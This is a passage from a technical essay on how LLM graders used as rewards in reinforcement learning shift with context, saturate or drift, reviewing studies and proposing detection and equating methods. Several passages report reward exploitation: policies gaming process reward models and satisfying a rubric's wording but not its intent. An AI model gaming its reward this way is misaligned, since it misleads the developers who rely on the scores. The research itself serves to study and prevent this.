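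$$s_t = q_t + c\,s_{t-1}$$

where q is the quality of a response and s is its score, both measured from a neutral point. The carry-over c is positive for assimilation toward the previous score and negative for contrast. It must lie between −1 and 1, or the scores would never settle.

Suppose the policy improves and quality rises permanently by D. The first score afterwards rises by D, the second by D(1 + c), the third by D(1 + c + c²), and so on. The total approaches

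$$\frac{D}{1-c}$$

With c = 0.2, the successive increases are 1, 1.2 and 1.24 times D, and they settle at 1.25D. With c = −0.2, they are 1, 0.8 and 0.84 times D, and they settle at about 0.83D. Someone who watched the average reward would overestimate the improvement by a quarter in the first case and underestimate it by a sixth in the second.

The exact form of the model matters. If the grader instead takes a weighted average of the new quality and the previous score,

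$$s_t = (1-c)\,q_t + c\,s_{t-1}$$

then with c = 0.2 the increases are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.99 times D, and they settle at D. The log shows the right improvement a little late. A sudden change in quality would distinguish the two models, but nobody seems to have measured either of them in a training run.

If the grader scores every response in a group after the same history, the carry-over is the same for all of them, so the advantages don't change in either model. If the program adds the responses to the conversation one by one, each has a different predecessor. With c = 0.2 in the first model, a response scores 0.06 points higher after a score of 0.9 than after a score of 0.6, which is three times the gap between neighbouring responses in the worked group with qualities 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64.

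A feedback loop between grader and policy requires a history that affects some kinds of response more than others. Suppose the policy writes in two styles, A with quality 0.70 and B with quality 0.66, and let p be the share of style A in the grader's recent history. Under contrast, the grader might mark a style down as it becomes familiar:

$$s_A = 0.70 - hp, \qquad s_B = 0.66 - h(1-p)$$

With h = 0.1, the two scores are equal at p = 0.7. If style A becomes more common than that, style B scores higher and the policy moves back. Training settles on a mixture in which 30 percent of responses use style B, the worse style, whereas training with a separable grader would eliminate style B.

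Assimilation corresponds to a negative h, so familiar styles score higher. With h = −0.1, style B gets the higher score whenever it makes up more than 70 percent of the history. A policy that begins with mostly worse responses could therefore keep producing them. Comparing responses within a group can't cancel this effect, because the two styles receive different adjustments in the same group.

### Moving and fixed comparisons

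In joint scoring, the average score can stay flat while the policy improves, because the competing responses improve too. The better responses in each group can still receive higher advantages.

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues describe the reward as a moving target because the reward for an unchanged response falls as its competitors get stronger. They argue that this makes training less stable. They split the full gradient into a term for writing better responses and a term for the changing comparison. With consistent win-or-lose verdicts, the two terms cancel because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half. GRPO leaves out the second term, so it still pushes the policy toward responses that beat its current output. The changing comparison makes scores from different training steps incomparable, but it doesn't by itself remove the learning signal.

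Wang and colleagues instead compare each response with eight fixed responses from a reference policy. A response's reward then doesn't depend on its groupmates, so the externality disappears and the group's mean is an ordinary baseline again. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method, using two reward models and testing policies that did or did not reason before answering. Without repeated voting, the fixed comparison did better in 16 of 20 results and averaged about 0.8 points higher across all 20. The difference is small, and the fixed responses may have helped for reasons other than stability, such as their quality.

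A fixed comparison has the opposite weakness, because the policy can outgrow it. Suppose a response earns 1 if it beats a single fixed response and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the chance of winning. The probability that all G responses in a group get the same reward, and so provide no training signal, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For eight responses, this is less than 1 percent when p = 0.5, 43 percent when p = 0.9 and 92 percent when p = 0.99. The average reward tracks progress well at first, then levels off near 1, just as most groups stop providing a training signal. A fixed rubric can saturate in the same way, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* reports that policies reached saturation sooner in the second half of training.

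Using several fixed responses of different quality delays the problem, because a policy that always beats the weak ones may still lose to the strong ones. Wang and colleagues found that performance improved with more comparison responses but levelled off or declined slightly at 256, perhaps because many of them were too similar. More responses of the same quality make the measurement finer around that quality, but don't extend the range over which the reward can separate good responses from better ones.

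## Evidence from training runs

A grader can be sensitive to context without harming the policy, because many of the resulting score shifts cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Training runs are needed to measure how much the remaining shifts affect the policy. The runs described here mostly compare whole reward methods, such as separate scores and tournaments. None varies only the quality of the neighbouring responses, so they provide only indirect evidence about context effects.

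### A pointwise reward that stayed accurate

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A grader with 26 billion parameters read each response separately, without seeing the reference answer, and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. This probability was the reward. They calibrated the grader so that, for example, about 80 percent of the responses it scored at 0.8 would be correct. To do this, they fitted two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models, then froze the grader.

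Over 100 training steps, the policy wrote 25,600 responses, and the program also checked each one against the answer key. The grader's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The grader's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and the share of correct answers, was 0.074. A judge that used the same base model but took its probabilities from the next word had an error of 0.141.

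| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the MATH500 test (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Next-word judge | 75.5 |
| Calibrated grader | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

This is good evidence that not every grader fails as the policy's outputs change. The outputs did change in this run, with the average test response growing from 837 to 1,056 tokens, much as it did under the answer key. But the run was short and had only one seed. The grader was also frozen and read one response at a time, so the run tests its accuracy on new texts but not whether an old text keeps its score in a new context.

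The grader did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. On these problems, the grader gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 percent were correct. The share of wrong answers the grader accepted stayed at 9 to 10 percent during training, so its overconfidence seems to come from the choice of problems rather than from anything the policy learned.

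A different mix of answers can cause such an error even if every text keeps its score. Among the mathematics answers used for calibration, 36 percent were correct. Take a response that the grader scores at 0.5, and suppose the grader separates right from wrong answers equally well on the hard problems. The odds that the response is correct there are

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64} \approx 0.36$$

which is a probability of 27 percent, but the grader still reports 50. On ordinary problems the error should go the other way, because the policy is right more often than the four calibration models were, and the grader was indeed slightly underconfident there. The explanation is only approximate, since the grader also separated right from wrong answers less well on the hard problems.

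The mix of outputs also affects comparisons. In a small trial in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a language model judge compared attempts at a landing task. Policies trained on its comparisons learned an extra requirement in all five runs, but landed far less often than policies trained on perfect comparisons. Early in training, most attempts were failures of similar quality, and the judge's choices between them were close to chance. A judge with fixed weights can therefore become more useful as the policy improves.

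### Scores that bunch together

Saturation is a more common complaint about pointwise scores. In *AffectOmni*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about emotions and intentions in videos. A language model judge scored the reasoning in each response on criteria such as attention to faces and gestures. When the judge scored responses separately, more than 73 percent of the scores were between 9 and 10 on a common scale from 1 to 10.

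The team then showed the judge all four responses in a group and told it to compare them before giving differentiated scores. The standard deviation within groups rose from about 5 percent of the mean to 14 percent. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because the prompt asked for different scores and a judge that ranked the responses at random could also have produced that spread. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is optional in AffectOmni, would cancel the extra spread.

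Wang and colleagues credit joint scoring with raising the policy's average accuracy from 69.78 to 71.89 percent. However, they report the same two figures in their comparison of reward components, where 69.78 is the result with only the reward for attention to people and 71.89 is the result after they added a second reward for describing events in order. The gain may therefore not be due to joint scoring alone.

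The 2.1-point gain is also fragile. The average weights eight categories of question equally, and the published percentages imply that one of them, "When", has only 14 questions. Two more correct answers in that category account for 1.8 of the 2.1 points. If every question counted equally, the gain would be about half a point.

Bunched rewards can have causes other than the grader. In 57 percent of the groups in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong, so even a perfect check of the final answer would have given those groups no training signal.

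A rubric score can vary and still not help training. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Qwen2.5-7B wrote reasoning that a second, frozen model used to write code. When the reward depended only on whether the code worked, the pair solved 52.3 percent of test problems. Adding a pointwise rubric score for the reasoning lowered this slightly, to 51.6 percent. Multiplying the rubric score by how much the reasoning had helped the second model raised it to 54.9 percent. The plain rubric score may have rewarded reasoning that read well but did little to help the second model.

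### Tournaments

A tournament keeps scores from bunching together on a scale by asking the judge only to pick winners. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write long research reports. The policy wrote eight responses per question. The program shuffled them into groups of two or four, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, picked the best one or two in each group. Winners earned a point and advanced to the next round. The program ran the tournament up to eight times per question, then rescaled the responses' point totals so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1.

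The random draw in a knockout tournament makes a response's reward depend on context even when the judge is perfectly consistent. In a single tournament of eight, the best response always earns three points. The second best earns two if it meets the best in the final (probability 4/7), one if they meet in the second round (2/7) and none if they meet in the first (1/7). Repeating the tournament with new draws averages out this luck.

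But repetition can't show that all the responses are equally good, because the judge must always name winners. If it picks them at random, the rescaling stretches the remaining differences to the full range from 0 to 1, so small or accidental differences can become large rewards before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The next table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports. The tournament averages cover the ten settings that Yang and colleagues tried.

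| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per response | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores for each criterion, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores for each criterion, normalized separately (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The untrained policy scored 32.1, so training on a single overall score had produced no improvement by step 1,100. This fits the claim that pointwise scores become less useful, but GDPO also used pointwise scores and improved by 10 points between the two checkpoints. At step 1,100, GDPO led the simpler combination of criterion scores by 9.5 points, more than twice the best tournament's lead over GDPO. How a program combines scores can evidently matter more than whether the judge sees other responses.

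The paper's headline gain of 4.52 points is the lead of its best tournament setting over the win-rate method. That setting led GDPO, the strongest baseline at that point, by 4.38 points. Both figures compare the best of ten settings with single baselines, and four of the ten finished below GDPO. Scores also varied widely between settings. With groups of four, the final score was 46.0 with three tournaments per question, 50.3 with four and 55.1 with eight. There were no repeated runs to show how much of this variation was due to chance.

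Yang and colleagues used the same judge for training and evaluation, so some of the gains may reflect that judge's preferences. They report that the method also works with other policies and judges. They don't use the average tournament reward to track progress, because the opponents change along with the policy.

### A shared label that inflated the score

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer context effect, which arose while training a process reward model, a model that judges the individual steps of a solution. To train it without human labels, the researchers put several mathematics solutions into one prompt, each with a proposed label for the position of its first wrong step. They inserted plus and minus signs after the steps to match the labels. They then used the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigned to the signs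 to calculate a joint score, with higher probabilities giving a higher score. They cite OpenPipe's RULER among their reasons for judging solutions together.

The joint score could be high when every solution had the same label, even if those labels were wrong. If the prompt marks the third step as the first error in four solutions, the language model assigns a higher probability to the same label for the fifth. A reward model trained on this score could therefore get a high reward by giving every solution the same label, so Gadetsky and colleagues added a correction.

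This is assimilation toward earlier verdicts on other texts, and it appears when the labels change but the solutions don't. It supports the idea that later verdicts shift toward the ones displayed, and an optimizer could exploit it. But the model being trained was the reward model, not a policy, and the finished reward model reads each solution separately.

The finished reward model worked well in several policy training runs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3 percent on three mathematics tests after training with it, compared with 43.2 percent after training with the answer key. A similar reward model trained on human labels for each step failed within 50 iterations of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the policy learned to exploit it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited both reward models. Removing neighbouring responses from the prompt therefore doesn't protect a grader from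 texts it overrates.

### Several criteria in one call

Batching can also mean grading one response against several criteria in a single call. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each response against a list of criteria, either in a separate call for each criterion or in one call for the whole list. Each call contained only one response, so the comparison provides no evidence about how neighbouring responses affect grades. In the single call, however, the judge's verdicts on earlier criteria were in its context when it assessed later ones.

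Policies trained with batched criteria had lower average scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. The mean drop across all 16 was 0.8 points out of 100, but it disappeared for Qwen3-1.7B when the rewards came from the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B, which was not used in training, did the final scoring.

Zhang and colleagues also saved responses from training and had the judges assess them in both formats. Batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accepted more criteria at every position in the list, especially near the beginning and middle. In every setting, batching also increased the share of training groups whose rewards were all equal.

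Less accurate verdicts can still produce a better policy. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the trained policies scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scale produced fewer ties, which gave GRPO more differences to learn from. A developer who finds that context lowers a grader's accuracy therefore still needs to test the effect on the policy.

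### The rubric-drift hypothesis

The effective meaning of a rubric might also change during training while its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao (2026) call this semantic drift in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They present the concept as a synthesis of existing literature and say that validating their proposed measure is an open problem.

They suggest three causes. The policy's outputs change, so a criterion such as factual accuracy applies to different cases. The policy also learns to satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its intent. Finally, the judge may change if developers retrain it during the run.

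Of these, only retraining the judge is a grader shift. The other two only change which texts the judge sees. This matters for the measure that Shan and Shao propose, which compares the scores of fixed responses at the start and at step t:

$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

With a frozen pointwise judge, this measure should vary only randomly, no matter how badly the policy is exploiting the rubric. A joint grader could give a different result if the program graded the fixed responses alongside the policy's latest output.

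Shan and Shao cite EvoLM, a system that learns its own rubrics, as direct evidence for the hypothesis. Its criteria developed from general requirements, such as mathematical accuracy, into specific facts, such as the correct answer to a problem. Because the rubric's wording changed, this example doesn't test the hypothesis, which is about wording that stays the same. The hypothesis is still plausible for joint graders and retrained judges.

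### A training experiment that would test the whole chain

The studies differ in what they changed and in whether they judged the same responses under more than one condition.

| Study | What changed | Same responses judged again? | Policies trained under each condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | The reward | No | Yes |
| *Correct Is Not Enough* | The reward formula | No | Yes |
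| Wang and colleagues (AffectOmni) | Separate or joint scoring, perhaps also the rewards | Unclear | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Scores, pairs or tournaments | No | Yes |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Labels on the solutions | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Criteria per call | Yes | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues' design is the closest to what is needed. A test of context would apply it to neighbouring responses instead of criteria. The test could start with an ordinary training run that uses a frozen joint grader and saves the policy at regular intervals.

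In a regrading test, the experimenter picks four target responses for each of several hundred prompts, two from the first checkpoint and two from the last. The grader scores all four alongside four other responses from the first checkpoint, and then alongside four others from the last. The experimenter keeps the instructions, response scale and group size the same, and repeats each grading with the responses in several random orders.

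The average score of the targets isn't the main result, because a shift common to all of them cancels in GRPO. For target i, let E and L stand for its average score in the early and the late context, and let the bars stand for the averages over the four targets. The change that matters is

$$d_i = (L_i - \bar L) - (E_i - \bar E)$$

Suppose the targets score 4, 5, 6 and 9 in the early context. If they score 3, 4, 5 and 8 in the late context, every d is zero. If they score 3, 3.5, 4 and 8 instead, the third target moves from exactly average to 0.6 points below average, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to avoid it.

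Late responses may differ from early ones in length and style as well as quality. To control for this, the experimenter can add a third context of unusually good responses from the first checkpoint, found by sampling many and keeping the best. If these shift the targets' scores as the late responses do, quality is the likely cause. Distinguishing range effects from rank effects would still require the range-by-skew design.

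**Training.** The experimenter then trains copies of the first checkpoint with the same prompts and settings. In each call, the grader scores one new response, and only the neighbours differ between conditions:

| Condition | Neighbours in the grader's prompt |
|---|---|
| Early context | Fixed responses from the first checkpoint |
| Late context | Fixed responses from the last checkpoint |
| Moving context | The other responses in the current group |
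| Alone | None |

The comparison between the early and late contexts is the easiest to interpret because the prompts have the same format and the neighbours stay fixed during training. In the moving context, responses also affect each other's rewards, so the theorem about group-dependent rewards applies and a difference from the other contexts could have two causes.

The final evaluation must not rely on the training grader. For mathematics problems, researchers could check the policies' answers against answer keys withheld from the grader, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs. For open-ended tasks, people could compare the policies' responses without knowing which policy produced them.

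Single runs would not be enough, since Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one checkpoint twice and got 74.85 and 73.90 percent without any further training. If final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, five runs per condition have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true two-point difference. Detecting a one-point difference with the same reliability takes about 17. That is feasible for a small policy, since Agnihotri and Kapoor needed only one GPU for the policy and another for the grader.

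Before starting long training runs, an experimenter could run a test that takes less compute. At each saved checkpoint, they can compute the weight updates that the early-context and late-context scores would produce for the same responses. If the updates are almost identical, long training runs are less likely to show a difference.

| Gaps between targets | Trained policies | Likely explanation |
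|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Similar | Any context effect cancels |
| Changed | Similar | The distortion averages out or is too small to detect |
| Changed | Different | The context effect reaches the policy |
| Unchanged | Different | Context affects responses that the saved sample did not include |

The last outcome is possible because each policy learns to write new kinds of response during training. Regrading the final policies' responses in both contexts would test that explanation.

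## Methods for detecting and correcting grader shifts

If the average reward changes in the middle of a training run, a developer can test for a grader shift with a calibration set, which is quicker than training several policies. The set consists of saved responses with known scores, which the grader scores again at intervals.

### An alarm for a changed judge

Li builds this check into an alarm that a team can watch continuously. Li designed it for monitoring finished products, but most of the method would also work in training:

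1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside items that people have scored, and records the judge's score for each. All scores run from 0 to 1.
2. At regular intervals, the program draws one of these items at random and has the current judge score it again.
3. The program calculates the gap between the judge's score y and the human score h, rescaled to run from 0 to 1: g = (y − h + 1)/2.
4. It then places a bet that the judge has become harsher. The bet starts with a wealth of 1, which the program multiplies each time by 1 + λ(q − g). Here q is the average gap at the start and λ is the size of the bet. A second bet, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient.
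5. The alarm goes off when the wealth of any bet reaches a threshold.

Suppose q is 0.50, and the judge now gives 0.7 to an item that people scored at 0.8. Then g is 0.45, and with λ = 1 the wealth grows by 5 percent. After 95 results like this, the wealth would pass 100.

The alarm stays valid however often the team checks it. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average. The program chooses λ using only earlier results, so every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. If the program stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 100, and this happens with probability P, those cases contribute at least 100P to the expected wealth. The wealth can't be negative, so 100P can't exceed 1, and P is at most 1 percent. This is Ville's inequality. With five criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so a threshold of 100 limits the overall risk of a false alarm to 10 percent.

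Repeating an ordinary significance test adds another chance of a false alarm each time. Li repeatedly applied a test at the 5 percent level to a rolling window of scores, as is common in industry, and got false alarms in 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

The guarantee depends on an accurate starting average. If a grader's scores vary between calls, grading each item only once leaves a small error in q, which could cause a false alarm in a long enough run. Grading each item several times at the start would reduce this risk.

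Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed after item 300. In one test, a newer model replaced the judge and raised scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. With 200 calibration items and one regrading for every five ordinary items, the alarm detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 calibration items and one regrading for every twenty, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each type of text. In the first setup, the median delay for assistant responses was 498 items, or about 100 regradings. *DeepSeek-R1* used 512 responses per training step, so this delay is roughly one step. Regrading at that rate would increase the number of grader calls by about a fifth.

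A harsher judge also lowers the scores of ordinary items, so the alarm for a worse product may go off before the calibration alarm. Li's rule therefore attributes the drop in scores to the judge if the calibration alarm goes off before the product alarm or within a set window of items after it. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. On summaries, where the stricter prompt changed scores more, the longer window eliminated these errors.

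The program needs human scores to tell whether the grader's new scores are better or worse than the old ones, but not to detect a change. Because the human scores stay fixed, it could detect a change by subtracting the grader's original scores from the new ones instead, probably with less noise.

### Calibration items among the policy's responses

Li proves that a change in the product can't affect the calibration scores, because the judge reads each calibration item by itself. For the same reason, the method can't detect context effects.

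To detect shifts that occur when a grader scores responses together, the program has to grade the calibration items among the policy's responses. But an improving policy can also change the calibration items' scores in that setting. A training run with a joint grader therefore needs to grade the calibration items both with and without the policy's responses.

| Score in a fresh prompt | Score among the policy's responses | Likely cause |
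|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No grader shift, so a change in average reward comes from the policy |
| Same | Different | Context |
| Different | Different by the same amount | New grader weights or instructions |
| Different | Different by another amount | A changed grader and a context effect |

A calibration response must answer the same prompt as the other responses in the grading call, so the developer has to save responses to prompts that will come up again. The program can copy the grading call, replace one of the policy's responses with a saved one, and use the resulting scores only for monitoring. Several saved responses of different quality are better than one because they can show whether a shift varies with quality, whereas a shift common to the whole group cancels in GRPO.

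The best evidence for placing reference items in the live stream comes from human judges. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent of the total over the period, and for the same pair their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

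Chen and colleagues corrected for the drift by using other unchanged models as a reference. For 18 frequently judged models, the "both are bad" share rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After they subtracted, for each model, the monthly changes in pairs that didn't include it, the average rise was 0.19 points. This worked because the drift was common to nearly all the models, and because the same public judged the reference pairs in the same months. A frozen grader doesn't retain last month's answers, so there is no reason to expect it to become stricter in the same way.

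### How many items a check needs

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much scores change between model versions. Twelve models graded each of 977 Brazilian student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli registered the main analysis before collecting the data. All five version changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain.

| Version change | Shift in average score |
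|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Correlation with human scores would not reveal such shifts. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve models, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

In a further exploratory analysis, Sunkavalli tested how many essays a monitor needs. Comparing the scores of the same 20 essays under the old and new versions detected four of the five changes, each at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, required about 100 essays. The change in score varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average change across 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points, which can easily hide a shift of 19.

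This monitor needs fewer gradings than Li's partly because it compares each essay with its own earlier score. It suits a single check after a known update. If a developer repeated it at every training step, false alarms would accumulate, a problem that Li's method prevents.

### Putting scores back on one scale

Once a shift is known, equating can correct for it. Exam boards use equating to make scores from different versions of a test comparable. In the example below, an old and a new grader have scored the same five calibration responses.

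| Old grader | New grader | Mean equating | Linear equating | Equipercentile equating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 11 | 10 |

The old scores average 6 and the new ones average 5, so mean equating adds 1 to every new score. Linear equating also matches the spread. The old scores are twice as spread out, so it converts a new score x to 6 + 2(x − 5). Equipercentile equating matches ranks, so the second-highest new score becomes the second-highest old score. If the new grader gives a later response 5.5, the converted score is 6.5 with mean equating, 7 with linear equating and 8 with equipercentile equating.

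Equipercentile equating fits these five responses perfectly, but with so few responses it also fits their random variation. Sunkavalli found that it matched human scores worst of the three methods. Without correction, the models' typical error on new essays was 191 points. Mean equating reduced it to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. With 100 essays, linear equating reduced it to 154 and equipercentile equating to 178. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 essays. Most of the error remained because the models' scores also differed from the human scores in ways that varied from essay to essay. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and contain errors too.

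Equating works much better for keeping a record consistent over time. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make an unchanged group of students appear to lose 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points across repetitions.

In GRPO, mean and linear equating leave the advantages unchanged if the program divides by the group's standard deviation and the grader's score is the whole reward. Both methods are still useful for reading the log, applying a pass mark or combining the score with another reward. None of the three equating methods can reverse the order of two responses, so they can't repair a context effect that changed which response scored higher. A joint grader may also need a different conversion for every group, since each group is a different context.

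### Choosing a comparison response

A grader can judge every response alongside the same comparison response, but that comparison response has to be of suitable quality. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* with 22 models, five judges and 750 requests. They used each model in turn as the comparison for all the others, and checked the resulting ranking against one based on every possible pair.

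Models of moderate strength worked best as the source of comparison answers. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 with answers from Gemma 3 27B, 0.83 with answers from the weak Llama 4 Maverick, and 0.82 with answers from o3, the strongest model. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those requests were no help in ranking the others. Only 45 percent of comparisons against o3 distinguished between two models, compared with 61 percent for o3 Mini, the most informative choice.

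A fixed comparison response stops distinguishing between a policy's responses once the policy consistently produces better ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the best comparison model must become stronger as the models it is used to rank improve.

A training experiment suggests that starting with a very strong reference text is worse than starting with a weak one. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long texts and rewarded it for beating a reference text. The model's score on a writing test rose from 83.7 to 86.8 when the references were texts it had written before training, and to 87.0 when they came from the stronger Qwen-Plus, but fell to 82.5 when they were the best available texts. Early in training, the model rarely beat the best texts, so it received few rewards to learn from.

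Lei and colleagues gave each writing task a list of references ordered from worst to best. Whenever the policy beat the current reference, the program moved to the next one. The average over three writing tests was 84.5, compared with 83.8 for a fixed two-stage schedule and 83.4 for no schedule. The gain over the fixed schedule is small, given standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.5. Each change of reference deliberately shifts the grader, so average rewards before and after it are not comparable.

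In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare responses with one picked at random from the current group, so the reference changes automatically with the policy. They considered reusing the best response from an earlier round but expected it to become outdated quickly. If the chosen response wins or loses more than 80 percent of its comparisons, they discard the group. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also uses a random group member as the reference when training a story-writing model. This method keeps the reference close to the policy's level, but a response's reward then depends on which group member was drawn, and the average reward is a poor measure of progress.

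Comparing each response with a shared one also takes less compute than comparing all pairs. If the shared response is a member of the group, a group of eight needs seven comparisons instead of 28. The saving can be considerable. The training run in *Open Rubric System* (2026) used 128 GPUs for the judge alone and spent only 13 percent of its time updating the policy's weights.

### Recalibrating a grader as its cases change

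A grader can also become less accurate without any grader shift if the policy starts to write responses that the grader judges badly. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested whether rewriting the grader's prompt at intervals helps. Two judge models scored 500 turns of customer-service conversations, and the mix of good and bad turns changed abruptly after turn 214. After some turns, a program used the human scores collected so far to improve the judges' instructions or examples.

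The rewritten prompts worked well until the change. In streams that began with low scores, two versions of a method that rewrites only the rubric reduced the GPT judge's error by 54 and 58 percent compared with the original prompt. Immediately after the change, their error was 8 and 12 percent higher than the original prompt's, but by the end of the stream, after further rewriting, it was 32 and 25 percent lower. Most of the other methods also recovered only partly. The prompts may have become too specialized to the earlier cases, but Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish the cause.

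Rewriting the rubric whenever the average error over the last 20 turns became too high gave an overall error of 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.53 when the rubric was rewritten on a fixed schedule. The error-triggered method required more frequent rewriting, and the experiment assumed that an accurate human score arrived immediately after every turn.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) recalibrates the grader's weights as the policy changes. Its reward model learns to distinguish human demonstrations from the policy's responses. The training program refits the reward model to recent responses between policy updates, because features that distinguish the first policy's responses from human ones may no longer do so later.

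Every recalibration also shifts the grader, so a developer should regrade the calibration set with both the old and new versions before comparing rewards from before and after the change. New human scores may follow a different standard from old ones, as the Chatbot Arena votes did, so people should rescore some of the old items along with the new.

### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in whether they block the policy's influence on the grader or only reduce its effects.

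| Remedy | Grader cost | Route it closes | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts with a cached prefix | Similar to joint scoring | Other responses, running conversations and displayed scores | Tied scores and mistakes on new kinds of response |
| Fixed, balanced history | One extra text to read, which can be cached | Changes in the history | A constant bias |
| Random grouping | One full grading per regrouping | None | A shift when all the neighbours improve |
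| Periodic recalibration | Regrading and new human scores | None | Disagreement about individual responses |

**Fresh prompts.** Of these remedies, only grading each response alone removes every way the judgment context can shift a score, provided that any examples in the prompt stay fixed. It need not take much more computation than joint scoring. Suppose the instructions and question take up 1,500 tokens and each of eight responses takes up 500. Eight separate prompts contain 16,000 tokens, but if the computer stores and reuses its work on the shared prefix, it processes only 5,500, the same as for one joint prompt. This reuse doesn't let one response affect another's score, because the prefix contains no responses. Grading responses alone does lose the benefits of direct comparison, and the scores often bunch together. Retraining the grader or rewriting its rubric can still shift the scores.

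**Balanced histories.** If a grader needs examples or a running conversation, the program can show it the same mixture of good and bad items every time. This keeps the context constant but doesn't make it neutral, since balanced histories also shifted verdicts in chutapp's experiment. A balanced history made from the policy's recent responses would change over time, because both its good and bad items would improve. In joint scoring, a developer could add one very weak and one excellent fixed response to every group, though nobody appears to have tested this. Under range-frequency theory, the range values would stay steady as long as the policy's responses fell between those two, but their ranks would still depend on the rest of the group.

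**Random grouping.** Grading each response several times, each time in a new random group, and averaging the scores reduces the effect of any particular grouping, much as voting over several orders reduces order effects. The other responses in each group still come from the current policy, so their average quality rises as the policy learns. Mixing in saved responses from earlier training steps would slow this change but not stop it.

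**Periodic recalibration** is the only one of the four remedies that addresses a retrained grader, a rewritten rubric or a new kind of response. However, the correction comes after the policy has learned from the shifted scores.

Prompt warnings, contrastive decoding and Team-GRPO leave all of these routes open.
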